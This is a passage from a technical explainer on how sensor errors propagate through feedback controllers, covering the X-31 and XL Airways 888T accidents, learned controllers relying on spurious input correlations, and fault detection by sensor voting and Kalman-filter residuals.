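Tightening the control to k = 1 per second doesn't change when the aircraft reaches the trees, although the reading settles only 2.3 mm above 60 m. The value of k does affect the response to fast errors. For an error that oscillates at ω radians per second, the size of T is k/√(k² + ω²). If vibration makes the reading swing by 1 m once a second, the aircraft moves by less than 2 cm with k = 0.1 and by about 16 cm with k = 1. A controller can therefore look robust to sensor errors in a rough-air flight test even though it has no protection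 against slow ones.

### Offset, scale error, delay and a frozen value

The derivation treats the error as a number added to the reading, but sensors also go wrong in ways that change the loop itself. The table gives four examples for the aircraft with k = 0.1.

| Error | Reading | Result at a set value of 60 m | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | x + 8.3 m | Settles at 51.7 m | None |
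| Scale error | 1.2x | Settles at 50 m | Loop gain rises by 20% |
| Delay | x from 2 seconds ago | Settles at 60 m | Phase margin falls by 11° |
| Frozen value | Always 60.5 m | Descends at 5 cm/s | No feedback left |

An *offset*, such as the one caused by the falling ground-level pressure, leaves the response to movement unchanged, so the aircraft is as stable as before but flies at the wrong height.

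A *scale error* multiplies the reading, and therefore the loop gain, by a factor g. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. *Controller Design* gives 2 to 5 as reasonable values. A sensor with g = 1.2 reduces a margin of 2 to about 1.7, so the loop still works but has less room for other errors. A value of g below 1 normally makes the loop slower, and it can also make the loop unstable if the plant is unstable without active control. Cold air produces a mild scale error in the survey aircraft. If the barometer reads 64 m at a true height of 60 m, g is 1.07, and the aircraft settles just under 4 m too low.

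With a *delay*, the sensor eventually gives the right reading, so there is no lasting error in height, but the controller keeps correcting for a position the aircraft has already left. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, measured at the frequency where the loop gain is 1. *Controller Design* gives 30° to 60° as reasonable values. A delay of τ seconds uses up ωτ radians of the margin, where ω is that frequency. The simplified aircraft has a margin of 90°, so it could tolerate delays up to 15.7 seconds at k = 0.1, but only 1.57 seconds at k = 1. Tighter control therefore makes the loop less tolerant of a slow sensor, such as a barometer with a partly blocked opening.

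With a *frozen value*, the reading no longer depends on the height, so there is no loop and T doesn't apply. If the barometer freezes at 60.5 m, the controller keeps commanding a descent of 5 cm/s, and the aircraft reaches the trees in about seven minutes. A controller with integral action does worse, because a constant error makes its command keep growing. Boyd warns against letting such a system run without feedback. If the value freezes at exactly 60 m, the command stays at zero even as gusts move the aircraft, and the reading looks perfect apart from the missing noise.

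An offset in one quantity can also act as a scale error in another loop. That destroyed a research aircraft in 1995.

### A false airspeed that changed the gains: the X-31

The X-31 was an experimental jet that the United States and Germany built to study flight at very steep angles of attack. At higher speeds, the same movement of a control surface turns an aircraft harder. The flight computers therefore changed the controller's gains according to measured conditions, a method called gain scheduling. In the normal mode, these conditions were Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), pressure altitude and angle of attack.

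The Mach number depended on a probe at the nose that measured the pressure of the oncoming air. The team had replaced the standard probe with a Kiel probe, which NASA credits with giving accurate air data at high angles of attack, but the new probe had no heater. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that researchers had thought heating unnecessary in the desert. The newsletter Flight Test Safety Fact reports that the aircraft had flown with the new probe for 20 months and more than 300 flights. Levine's *X-31's loss* reports that wind-tunnel tests after the accident showed that the Kiel probe iced up more easily than the original. The change had reduced the error from one environmental variable but increased the sensitivity to another, and hundreds of flights in dry air had provided little evidence of this.

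NASA's *Flying Beyond the Stall* describes the flight of 19 January 1995, when the pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, was flying near cloud at over 20,000 feet. He reported 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20°, an angle at which the airspeed should have been about 135 to 140 knots. A test device that worked only below 200 knots then failed to respond. Lang had turned on the probe's heating, but the switch was not connected to anything. During the descent, the indicated airspeed fell to between 48 and 100 knots, while the true value was about 170.

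Both errors are consistent with a blocked probe that traps old pressure. If the aircraft slows down or climbs after the blockage, the calculated airspeed is too high. As the aircraft descends into denser air, the calculated airspeed falls too low. The pressure inside the probe can stay nearly constant while the airspeed calculated from it keeps changing.

The computers set the gains for the false low airspeed, which made them far too high for the true airspeed. NASA doesn't give the values, but the force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed. A schedule that compensated exactly would therefore raise the gain by a factor of (170/100)² = 2.9 at an indicated 100 knots, and (170/48)² = 12.5 at 48 knots. The first factor can exceed a gain margin of 2 to 5, and the second far exceeds it. The aircraft oscillated and pitched up beyond the vertical. Lang ejected ten seconds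 after the first warning tone and was injured on landing. As the ice melted, the gains returned towards the right values and the empty aircraft stabilised before it hit the ground, which is strong evidence that the controller itself still worked.

The aircraft had two air data computers feeding four flight control computers, but both got their pressure from the same probe. Air data was redundant "electronically, but not mechanically", as Levine puts it. The only automatic check compared the two air data computers, which agreed because they had the same wrong input. Some of the team believed the software would also catch abrupt changes, but investigators found no code that did so. A backup mode with fixed gains could have controlled the aircraft from 450 knots down to landing, but the pilot had to select it and nobody did.

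According to NASA, the accident board found that simulations had clearly shown such a failure would be catastrophic, but nobody took corrective action. The safety analyses had assumed that bad air data would be obvious, for instance after a bird strike. This assumption is worth looking for in other projects. The pilot had a second airspeed indicator, connected to a separate tube, but it was near his right knee and he didn't check it.

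### What changes when the controller is a neural network

The X-31's engineers had chosen its gains and the readings that selected them. A neural network's gain is implicit in the function g that turns a reading y into a command g(y). For small changes, the gain is the slope of g at y. An offset in the reading can therefore change both the command and the loop gain, because the slope may be different at the wrong reading. The formula for T still works for small errors if K is the local slope, but an engineer has to measure that slope at every operating point that matters.

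A network may also lack integral action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, illustrates the problem with the example of a robot climbing a slope. A controller whose command is proportional to the current error needs some error to produce a steady push, so the robot settles below the set speed. A network that receives only the current readings has no sum of past errors to use, though it may have learned the right push for slopes it trained on. Networks with memory can learn to accumulate errors, but their designers have to test whether they did.

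Engineers sometimes add the missing integral by hand. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) concerns a machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. It warns that slow drifts and differences between training and use can leave the plasma at a steady offset from its set position, even if the loop is stable. The remedy is to add up the difference between the set and measured positions over time, then feed the total to the network as an extra input or use it to correct the network's output. This is sensible if the position measurement is right, but if the measurement has drifted, the integral moves the plasma by the full amount of the drift, and the reading then matches the set position even though the plasma is in the wrong place.

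*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025), which aims to eliminate steady-state error in reinforcement learning, defines the output as a function of the state alone. This definition cannot represent a sensor error that depends on the surroundings. Readers therefore need to check whether a claim of "zero steady-state error" refers to the sensor reading or to the true state.

A network's response is harder to predict outside its training range. Doubling a linear controller's input doubles its command, but a network's output outside that range depends on its architecture and on the weights training happened to produce. If the network's units level off for large inputs, as the common tanh function does, its slope can fall almost to zero, and the aircraft then behaves as if the reading were frozen. With other architectures, the output keeps rising in a straight line, possibly at an unsuitable slope.

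In the survey aircraft, any stable network that commands level flight at a reading of 60 m will hold the reading there during a slow pressure drift. But if the network also uses a camera, it will soon receive the 60 m reading together with an image taken at 45 m, a combination that was absent from training. Its response could be better or worse than a simple controller's. The formula for T doesn't predict which, because one of the inputs is now new.

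### Errors caused by the network's own actions

A network in a loop also influences which states it will meet next. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, divides the resulting errors into three kinds:

- *Closed-loop identification error* arises while engineers collect the data. An unstable machine needs a working controller during data collection, and that controller reacts to disturbances nobody measured. Its commands are therefore correlated with the disturbances, and the network may learn their effects as if they belonged to the machine.
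- *Action error* arises when engineers put the trained network into use with its parameters fixed. Its actions change which states the system visits, so parameters that were best for the training data are no longer best.
- *Tracking error* remains if the network keeps learning in use. The best parameters now move with the state, and the network's actual parameters lag behind them. In his simulation, Lippi measures this error by the difference between the state and the path it should follow.

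To estimate the action error, Lippi calculates how much the state changes with the network's parameters θ. Write the next state as f(x, u) and the network's command as g(x, θ). If M is the change in the state per unit change in θ, then from one time step to the next

Mₜ₊₁ = ΦMₜ + Λ

Φ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x)

Λ = (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂θ)

Φ describes how much of a small displacement survives one step, with the controller acting. Λ is the new displacement that a parameter change adds. If the loop is stable and these quantities are roughly constant, a parameter error θ̃ eventually moves the state by

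Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

For a single state, this is Λθ̃/(1 − Φ). If the parameter error adds 0.01 per step, the state eventually moves by 0.1 when Φ is 0.9, but by 1 when Φ is 0.99. The shift is larger at 0.99 because the loop recovers more slowly, so the error accumulates for longer.

Lippi then estimates that the shift raises the cost by ½ΔxᵀHΔx, where H is the curvature of the cost near its minimum. He concludes that any shift must make performance worse. That is slightly too strong, because his assumptions allow H to be zero in some directions, and a shift in one of those directions would not change the cost at this level of approximation.

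Lippi's equations contain no sensor error, but the same algebra can include one. An error b in the network's input changes its command by (∂g/∂x)b, which gives, for a single state,

Δx ≈ (∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x)b/(1 − Φ)

The survey aircraft keeps its height unless it receives a command to climb or descend, so ∂f/∂x is 1. Then 1 − Φ equals −(∂f/∂u)(∂g/∂x), and Δx is −b. As long as the loop is stable, the whole error passes into the true height whatever the network's slope, as it did with T = 1.

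Lippi tested his ideas on one simulated joint with a single state:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + 0.15xₜ³ + uₜ + wₜ

The disturbance w had a standard deviation of 0.025. During data collection, a conventional controller made the joint follow a wave with an amplitude of 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term is only 0.004, far below the disturbance, so the 150 samples contained almost no information about it. Lippi then added a small trained network to the conventional controller and commanded much larger movements. At x = 1 the cubic term is 0.15, six times the standard deviation of the disturbance.

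The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs with the network's parameters fixed. The table gives the mean squared difference from the intended path, averaged over the other 36 runs.

| Controller | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a fixed network | 0.122 |
| With a network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Learning too slowly | 0.71 |
| Learning too fast, without a limit on each step | 19.3 |

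The averages leave out the runs in which the fixed network diverged, and only for that reason does it look better than the conventional controller alone. Continued learning did very well at one of the three speeds and badly at the other two. In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller, which adjusts a few parameters in a fixed formula, had an error of 0.0062, so most of the benefit didn't require a network.

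The simulation is good evidence that a controller can fail when a hidden part of the dynamics starts to matter, but weaker evidence for the action error as Lippi defines it, because he changed the task when he switched on the network. The larger movements would have taken the joint outside its training range even if the network's own actions had not. Running the fixed network on the original small movements would have helped separate the two causes. The test also had no sensor errors, and it kept the conventional controller in the loop throughout, so it doesn't show what a network does on its own.

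Continued learning would not necessarily help with a drifting sensor either. The learning rule in Lippi's simulation has access to the true state, but in the survey aircraft it would have only the barometer's reading. That reading is 2.3 cm from its set value while the aircraft is descending into the trees, so the network would have almost no error to correct.

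## Checking whether a learned controller relies on a hidden coupling

Engineers can calculate the effect of a sensor error from the loop equations if they know how strongly the controller responds to that sensor. Training does not show which signals a learned controller uses, and the controller may rely on relations between readings that held only in one laboratory or one season. Engineers can test for this by changing one thing at a time and measuring how well the controller still does its task.

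### Why training uses any signal that helps

Training keeps changes that raise the score, even if they make the controller use signals the designer didn't intend it to use. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. A policy that infers the cup's position from the bowl can grasp the cup every time in training, so relying on the bowl doesn't lower its score.

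*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes the condition that a policy should meet as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action, u the feature that should determine it and v a cue that happened to accompany u in training. Once u is known, v should make no difference. A policy can break this condition even if u predicts the right action better than v does, because v may be easier to learn.

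A legitimate sensor can also get too much weight. Suppose the survey aircraft carries a laser rangefinder as well, which finds the ground through gaps in the trees. Air pressure doesn't affect it, but its random noise has a standard deviation of 2 m, against 1 m for the barometer. If the controller combines the readings as wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂, with y₁ from the barometer and y₂ from the rangefinder, the variance of the random error is

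w² + 4(1 − w)²

This is smallest at w = 0.8, so training at nearly constant pressure would put four-fifths of the weight on the barometer. If the ground-level pressure then falls by 1 hPa, the combined reading is 0.8 × 8.3 = 6.6 m too high. A controller that holds the combined reading at 60 m flies at 53.4 m, even though the aircraft has another sensor without this error.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits designed by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm tests a population of random designs, then builds the next generation by recombining and altering the better ones. Each design set the switches connecting 10 transistors on a circuit board, and a computer measured the real circuit's output. The goal was a steady 25 kHz oscillation without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

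Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone gave the algorithm nothing to improve. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise:

score = a + k(fₘᵢₙ/fₘₐₓ)(F − |F − f|)

Here a is the output's amplitude, f is its average frequency, F is the target frequency and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency across 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds rewards a steady signal. At 60 Hz or below, the score depends only on a.

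Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well with an output of only 10 to 50 millivolts and a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board acted as the aerial. The score was based only on the output signal, so a circuit could score well by picking up a signal instead of generating one.

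In earlier experiments, some other circuits worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because it gave them a path to 0 volts. A simulated circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope also worked, which confirmed the explanation.

Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so they didn't depend on the iron itself. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that they depended on an initial electric charge that only the original order produced.

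When the experimenters replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit didn't oscillate.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to make a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had no clock and used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip made of reconfigurable logic cells. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods some 100,000 times longer. After 5,000 generations, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

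To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and left it fixed if performance didn't get worse. The circuit needed 32 cells. Some of them had no connection that could affect the output, but fixing them still made performance worse. Thompson suggests they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. In one corner, the effect of each cell was too small for the automatic test to detect, but fixing all of them together noticeably reduced performance.

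During evolution the chip was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 °C. The finished circuit made occasional errors at 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman) reports that another group's evolved oscillator similarly ran at a slightly different frequency after its chip was swapped for another.

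Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He expected this to favour circuits that work on any chip of that type, but he had not yet tried it.

### From circuits to controllers

These evolved circuits had no fixed list of inputs, so any physical effect that reached the transistors could become one. A digital controller computes its commands from a list of numbers, so radio waves normally affect it only if they change or delay one of those numbers. A neural network also gives almost the same commands when copied to another computer, whereas an evolved circuit's behaviour changed when it was copied to other transistors. The hardware worth swapping when testing a digital controller is therefore mostly the sensors, wiring and actuators.

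Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions between sensor and environment that its programmer put in. A controller trained in simulation therefore can't learn to depend on an interaction the programmer left out, but a simulated test also can't show how that interaction would affect the real sensor.

The effect of an incomplete score also occurs in modern systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including systems that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose. Because they chose the accounts for being surprising, the collection is good evidence that this happens but little evidence of how often.

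### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can predict braking well from the light, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to use the road and drives better.

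As with the barometer, the controller relies on a relation that held throughout training but fails in use. The error is not in the measurement map, because the camera reads the brake light correctly.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. The policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations kept out of training, but many did worse when they had control. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert better and scored lower. An earlier experiment in a driving simulator, which they cite, gave the same pattern:

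| Policy's input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Image only | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

A reviewer who saw only the prediction errors would choose the controller that drives worse. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore poor evidence that a controller doesn't rely on a hidden coupling, even if the engineers kept those data out of training.

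To find the harmful inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network with randomly chosen inputs switched off. They then ran it on the task with different sets of inputs and used linear regression to estimate how each input affected the reward. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, but on the two control tasks a few tens of runs were enough to identify the right one. The regression assumes that the inputs' effects are additive. The method also works less well if each input mixes several quantities, as image pixels do. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

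*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies the starting state of each run and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide. This method doesn't require querying the expert again or knowing the reward.

### Correlated inputs in reinforcement learning

Learning from reward instead of from an expert doesn't remove the problem. Suau (2025) explains in *Breaking Habits* that a policy's own behaviour can create misleading correlations. For instance, if the survey aircraft always climbed at the same rate after launch, the time since take-off would predict its height. A policy could then use the clock to estimate height, but the estimate would be wrong if a heavier camera slowed the climb.

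In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks in which two features of the situation always went together in training, then tested the policies with the pairing broken. In one task, they trained a robot on nearby doors with low handles and distant doors with high handles, then tested it with the handle heights swapped.

The table gives the average reward in five of the tasks after the pairing was broken. A standard method, soft actor-critic, scores 1.00 under training conditions.

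| Pairing in training | Standard method | Trained with random noise | Trained with swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic by day, light traffic at night | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Red block on the right, green block on the left | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Block and target on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Side of the block and direction of the dirt to wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Height of the handle and distance of the door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

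Adding random noise to the training states gave little or no protection, and it made the result much worse for the coloured blocks. The method in the last column breaks the pairing during training by replacing one value in a recorded state with the corresponding value from an otherwise similar state. It did far better, but Ding and colleagues tested it only on states described by a few numbers, not on images.

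Every handle height and every door distance in the test had occurred in training. Only the combinations were new, so checking that each input stayed within its recorded range would have found nothing wrong. The low score for the doors doesn't prove that the policy used the wrong input, since the policy needs both the handle's height and the door's distance. The result for the coloured blocks is stronger evidence of that, because colour has nothing to do with lifting a block.

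A controller can rely on a pairing that is imperfect. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026), irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal in training and none in the test. Behavioural cloning had a test error of 7.0 with one type of network and 5.2 with another. A method designed to ignore such inputs had errors of 3.2 and 2.7, respectively.

### Robots that relied on their own position

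Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found such a dependence in real robots. They trained a robot to put a pen into a holder, always on a table 80 cm high. It received camera images and a reading of its own arm's position. They then changed the table height and counted the successes in 30 attempts:

| Policy's input | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
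|---|---|---|---|
| Images and arm position | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Arm position shifted to match the table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Arm position with random noise of up to 5 cm | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The position sensor was accurate at every height. The second row is the best evidence of the cause, because shifting that one reading restored every success. Demonstrations at ten table heights between 75 and 84 cm helped little, and the success rate at the two test heights was 12%.

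In another experiment, the background was the hidden cause of a robot's errors. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot pulled a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in training, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. When the robot was tested against white, it often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. After researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the training set, it succeeded in 84%.

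*PerturBot* (2026) explains why ordinary success rates don't reveal whether a policy relies on a misleading cue. As long as the cue and the proper evidence indicate the same action, a policy that uses either one succeeds. More data of the same kind don't help distinguish policies that use the cue from those that use the evidence.

### Running the checks

A check starts with a fixed task and a controller that has stopped learning. The tester has to judge performance by a measurement that the controller doesn't receive, because the control loop keeps the controller's own readings near their set values even when those readings are wrong.

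The most direct check is to vary one environmental variable and hold the others fixed. Engineers can't control the weather, but they can add 8.3 m to the barometer reading in software. If the true height then falls by 6.6 m, the controller gives the barometer a weight of 6.6/8.3 = 0.8. This tests only how the controller responds to a wrong reading, so engineers still need the chamber test from the sensitivity ranking to learn whether pressure affects the sensor. Like the ranking, the check can miss unlisted variables and combined effects.

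Engineers can also *remove or scramble one input*. Removing it usually means replacing it with a constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. If the barometer's input is frozen at 60 m, the combined reading is 48 + 0.2y₂, which equals 60 when the rangefinder reads 60 m. The aircraft still settles at the right height, though five times more slowly, and a test in calm air could suggest that the barometer hardly matters. If the input were frozen at 62 m instead, the aircraft would settle at 52 m.

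Scrambling replaces the input with values recorded at other times. It keeps the values realistic but can create combinations of inputs that never occur, so a drop in performance may only mean that the controller met an impossible situation. Taking the value from a moment when the other inputs were similar, as Ding and colleagues do in training, reduces this problem. If two inputs carry the same information, removing only one may have little effect because the controller can still use the other. Thompson's corner cells are a reason to try removing groups of inputs as well.

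Removing an input from a trained controller tests whether that controller uses it, while training a new controller without the input tests whether the task needs it. Zhao and colleagues ran both kinds of test, first shifting the position reading and then training policies without it.

Engineers can *swap nominally identical hardware* to find a dependence on one particular unit. Replacing a barometer can reveal that the controller had adapted to the old one's offset, but not that it relies on a coupling all barometers of that type share, such as the effect of the weather. A few swaps may also miss a rare difference. If one unit in ten behaves differently, ten randomly chosen replacements will all look normal about 35% of the time.

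Finally, engineers can *move the rig* to another room or site, which changes the lighting, wiring, temperature and nearby equipment at once, along with conditions nobody thought to list. If performance drops, they still have to change one condition at a time to find the cause. If it doesn't drop, the controller may still depend on something the two places share. The instruments usually move with the rig, so it is worth repeating the test with a different oscilloscope or none, and after restarting the equipment in a different order.

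Small differences between success rates can be due to chance. For what appears to be the same camera arrangement, Zhao and colleagues report 47 successes in 60 attempts in one place and a rate equal to 52 in 60 in another. A success rate can also stay the same for the wrong reason. *PerturBot* warns that a policy may withstand distracting objects only because it ignores vision. Engineers should therefore also change something the controller ought to respond to, such as the position of the pen, and check that its actions change.

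### What removing an input can cost

If an input is fragile, the simplest remedy is to train without it. In the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy that never received the misleading inputs avoided almost all of the loss that a standard policy suffered when those inputs became noise. But the designers knew in advance which inputs to leave out, and those inputs were useless for the task.

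The robot arm could do without its position reading because its cameras supplied the same information. With only an overhead camera, the policy without a position reading succeeded in 22% of attempts at the two new table heights. After Zhao and colleagues added two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, however, the overhead camera hurt performance. On a table 100 cm high, the robot failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. Zhao and colleagues also warn that image-only policies may need more training when the background changes.

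*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that permanently removing an input also removes information that other tasks may need. It describes a more selective method that removes the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed.

The error in the survey aircraft's combined reading from both sensors grows with the change in pressure. For a pressure error of b metres, the mean squared error is 0.8 + 0.64b². The rangefinder alone has a mean squared error of 4, which is five times that of the combined reading when b is zero. The two mean squared errors are equal when b is 2.2 m, which corresponds to a pressure change of 0.27 hPa.

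After 16 minutes of pressure changing at 1 hPa an hour, the rangefinder alone would be more accurate than the rangefinder and barometer together. It would therefore be more accurate for most of a three-hour flight in those conditions. The training flights are short and usually in steadier weather, so a comparison on them would favour keeping the barometer. Training with randomised pressure errors could reduce the controller's reliance on the barometer without removing the sensor.

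## Detecting a corrupted reading with other sensors and physical models

Training can make a controller rely less on a fragile sensor, but the aircraft still needs a monitor to detect when that sensor goes wrong during flight. The simplest monitors compare each reading with fixed limits, while more sensitive ones compare it with readings from other sensors or with predictions from a model of how the aircraft moves.

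### Range and rate limits

A range limit rejects a reading that makes no physical sense, such as a height of −500 m. A rate limit rejects a reading that changes faster than the aircraft can climb or descend. Both work with a single sensor and catch gross failures such as broken wires and short circuits.

Range and rate limits don't catch slow drift. The survey aircraft's barometer has random noise of 1 m, so two successive readings typically differ by 1.4 m from noise alone. If it gives one reading a second, a pressure fall of 1 hPa an hour adds only 2.3 mm between readings, about 600 times less than the noise does. A rate limit tight enough to catch that drift would reject almost every good reading. A range limit doesn't help either, because the controller holds the reading near 60 m.

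A monitor can also check that a reading changes enough. A working barometer with 1 m of noise that reports to the nearest 0.1 m almost never gives ten identical readings in a row, so such a run suggests a frozen value. This check works less well for a sensor whose reading should be steady, such as an angle-of-attack vane in smooth cruise.

### Voting among like sensors

With two sensors of the same type, a monitor can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can find the odd one out and continue with the other two, as Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* explains. A common method is to use the middle value. If three barometers read 60, 61 and 300 m, their mean is about 140 m but their middle value is 61 m.

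Voting works if the sensors go wrong independently. Suppose instead that falling pressure adds the same error b to two barometers at a true height x, with random noise v₁ and v₂. Their difference is

y₁ − y₂ = (x + b + v₁) − (x + b + v₂) = v₁ − v₂

The error cancels when the barometers are compared, so they agree just as well when b is 25 m as when it is zero. This is a common-cause error, so additional barometers would also give the wrong height.

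Even rare shared causes can account for most of the risk that several sensors fail together. If each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. If 5% of a sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of a shared failure is 50 in a million. That 5% therefore matters more than the number of sensors, and a reviewer should ask how the designers estimated it.

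### Two frozen sensors: XL Airways Germany flight 888T

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off the south coast of France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was a check of the plane's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, two of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight.

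Albright (2016) quotes the findings of the agency's final report in a case study of the accident. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. The vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. Both values were normal for cruise, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

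The crew then decided to test the protection that should prevent a stall. Airbus's manual for such flights specifies about 14,000 feet for this test, but the crew did it at about 3,000 feet. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen vanes didn't move. The protection therefore didn't activate, and the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were too low. The crew waited for the protection until the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The investigators took that warning as evidence that sensor 3 was still working.

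The frozen sensors were only one of the causes. The automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and nobody moved it back by hand when full thrust pushed the nose up further. But a warning that two sensors were stuck would have given the crew less reason to slow down so far.

The aircraft had information that contradicted the sensors. One computer calculated its weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. This comparison needed no extra vane and didn't depend on how many vanes agreed. However, the message referred to weight, so even a crew that noticed it would have had to work out that the sensors might be at fault.

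A similar failure in 2014 triggered a protection when it wasn't needed, instead of disabling it. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* describes an Airbus whose sensors wrongly showed an angle of attack of 4.5°, above the 4.2° limit for its speed. The flight computer followed a rule to accept two similar values, so it disregarded the one correct sensor. The protection then lowered the nose, although the aircraft was not close to a stall.

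The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring certain aircraft of this family to have new flight-control computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. A monitor can detect these blockages without a majority of good sensors by checking whether each vane moves when the aircraft changes speed or pitch.

### Comparison with an unlike sensor

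A common-cause error is least likely when the sensors being compared work on different physical principles. Satellite navigation measures height from the travel times of radio signals, so a change in ground-level air pressure barely affects it. The survey aircraft can therefore detect such a change by subtracting its satellite height from its barometer reading. If the pressure falls by 1 hPa, the difference rises by 8.3 m, even though the controller keeps the barometer reading at 60 m.

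A monitor can compare the heights from a laser rangefinder and a barometer only if both refer to the same level. Over flat ground, the operator can set both to zero before take-off. Over hills, the rangefinder measures the distance to the ground below, while the barometer measures height above the take-off point. The monitor then has to subtract the mapped terrain height, relative to the take-off point, from the barometer's reading, and any error in the map produces a false residual.

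When two unlike sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong, but a third sensor can help. If the barometer reads 60 m, the satellite receiver 52 m and the rangefinder 51 m, the barometer is probably wrong, because no obvious single cause would make the other two wrong by about the same amount. Engineers can check for such a cause by looking in the inventory of environmental variables for entries that appear under more than one sensor. Unlike sensors often share a power supply, a computer or a mounting, and an operator who zeroes them all at the wrong place gives them the same offset.

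### Residuals from a physical model

A physical model makes it possible to check a sensor's reading without a second sensor for the same quantity. Military Aerospace calls this virtual redundancy and notes that airspeed, attitude and acceleration are related, so a computer can estimate one from the others.

The usual tool is a Kalman filter. At each step it predicts the state from its previous estimate and the latest command, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new readings. It gives more weight to whichever source it takes to be more precise. Before making the correction, it calculates

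ν = y − Hx̂

V = HMHᵀ + R

d² = νᵀV⁻¹ν

Here x̂ is the predicted state, and the matrix H converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residual ν is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. M is the covariance of the prediction error and R is the covariance of the sensor noise, so V is the covariance that ν should have. If the model and both covariances are right and the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per reading.

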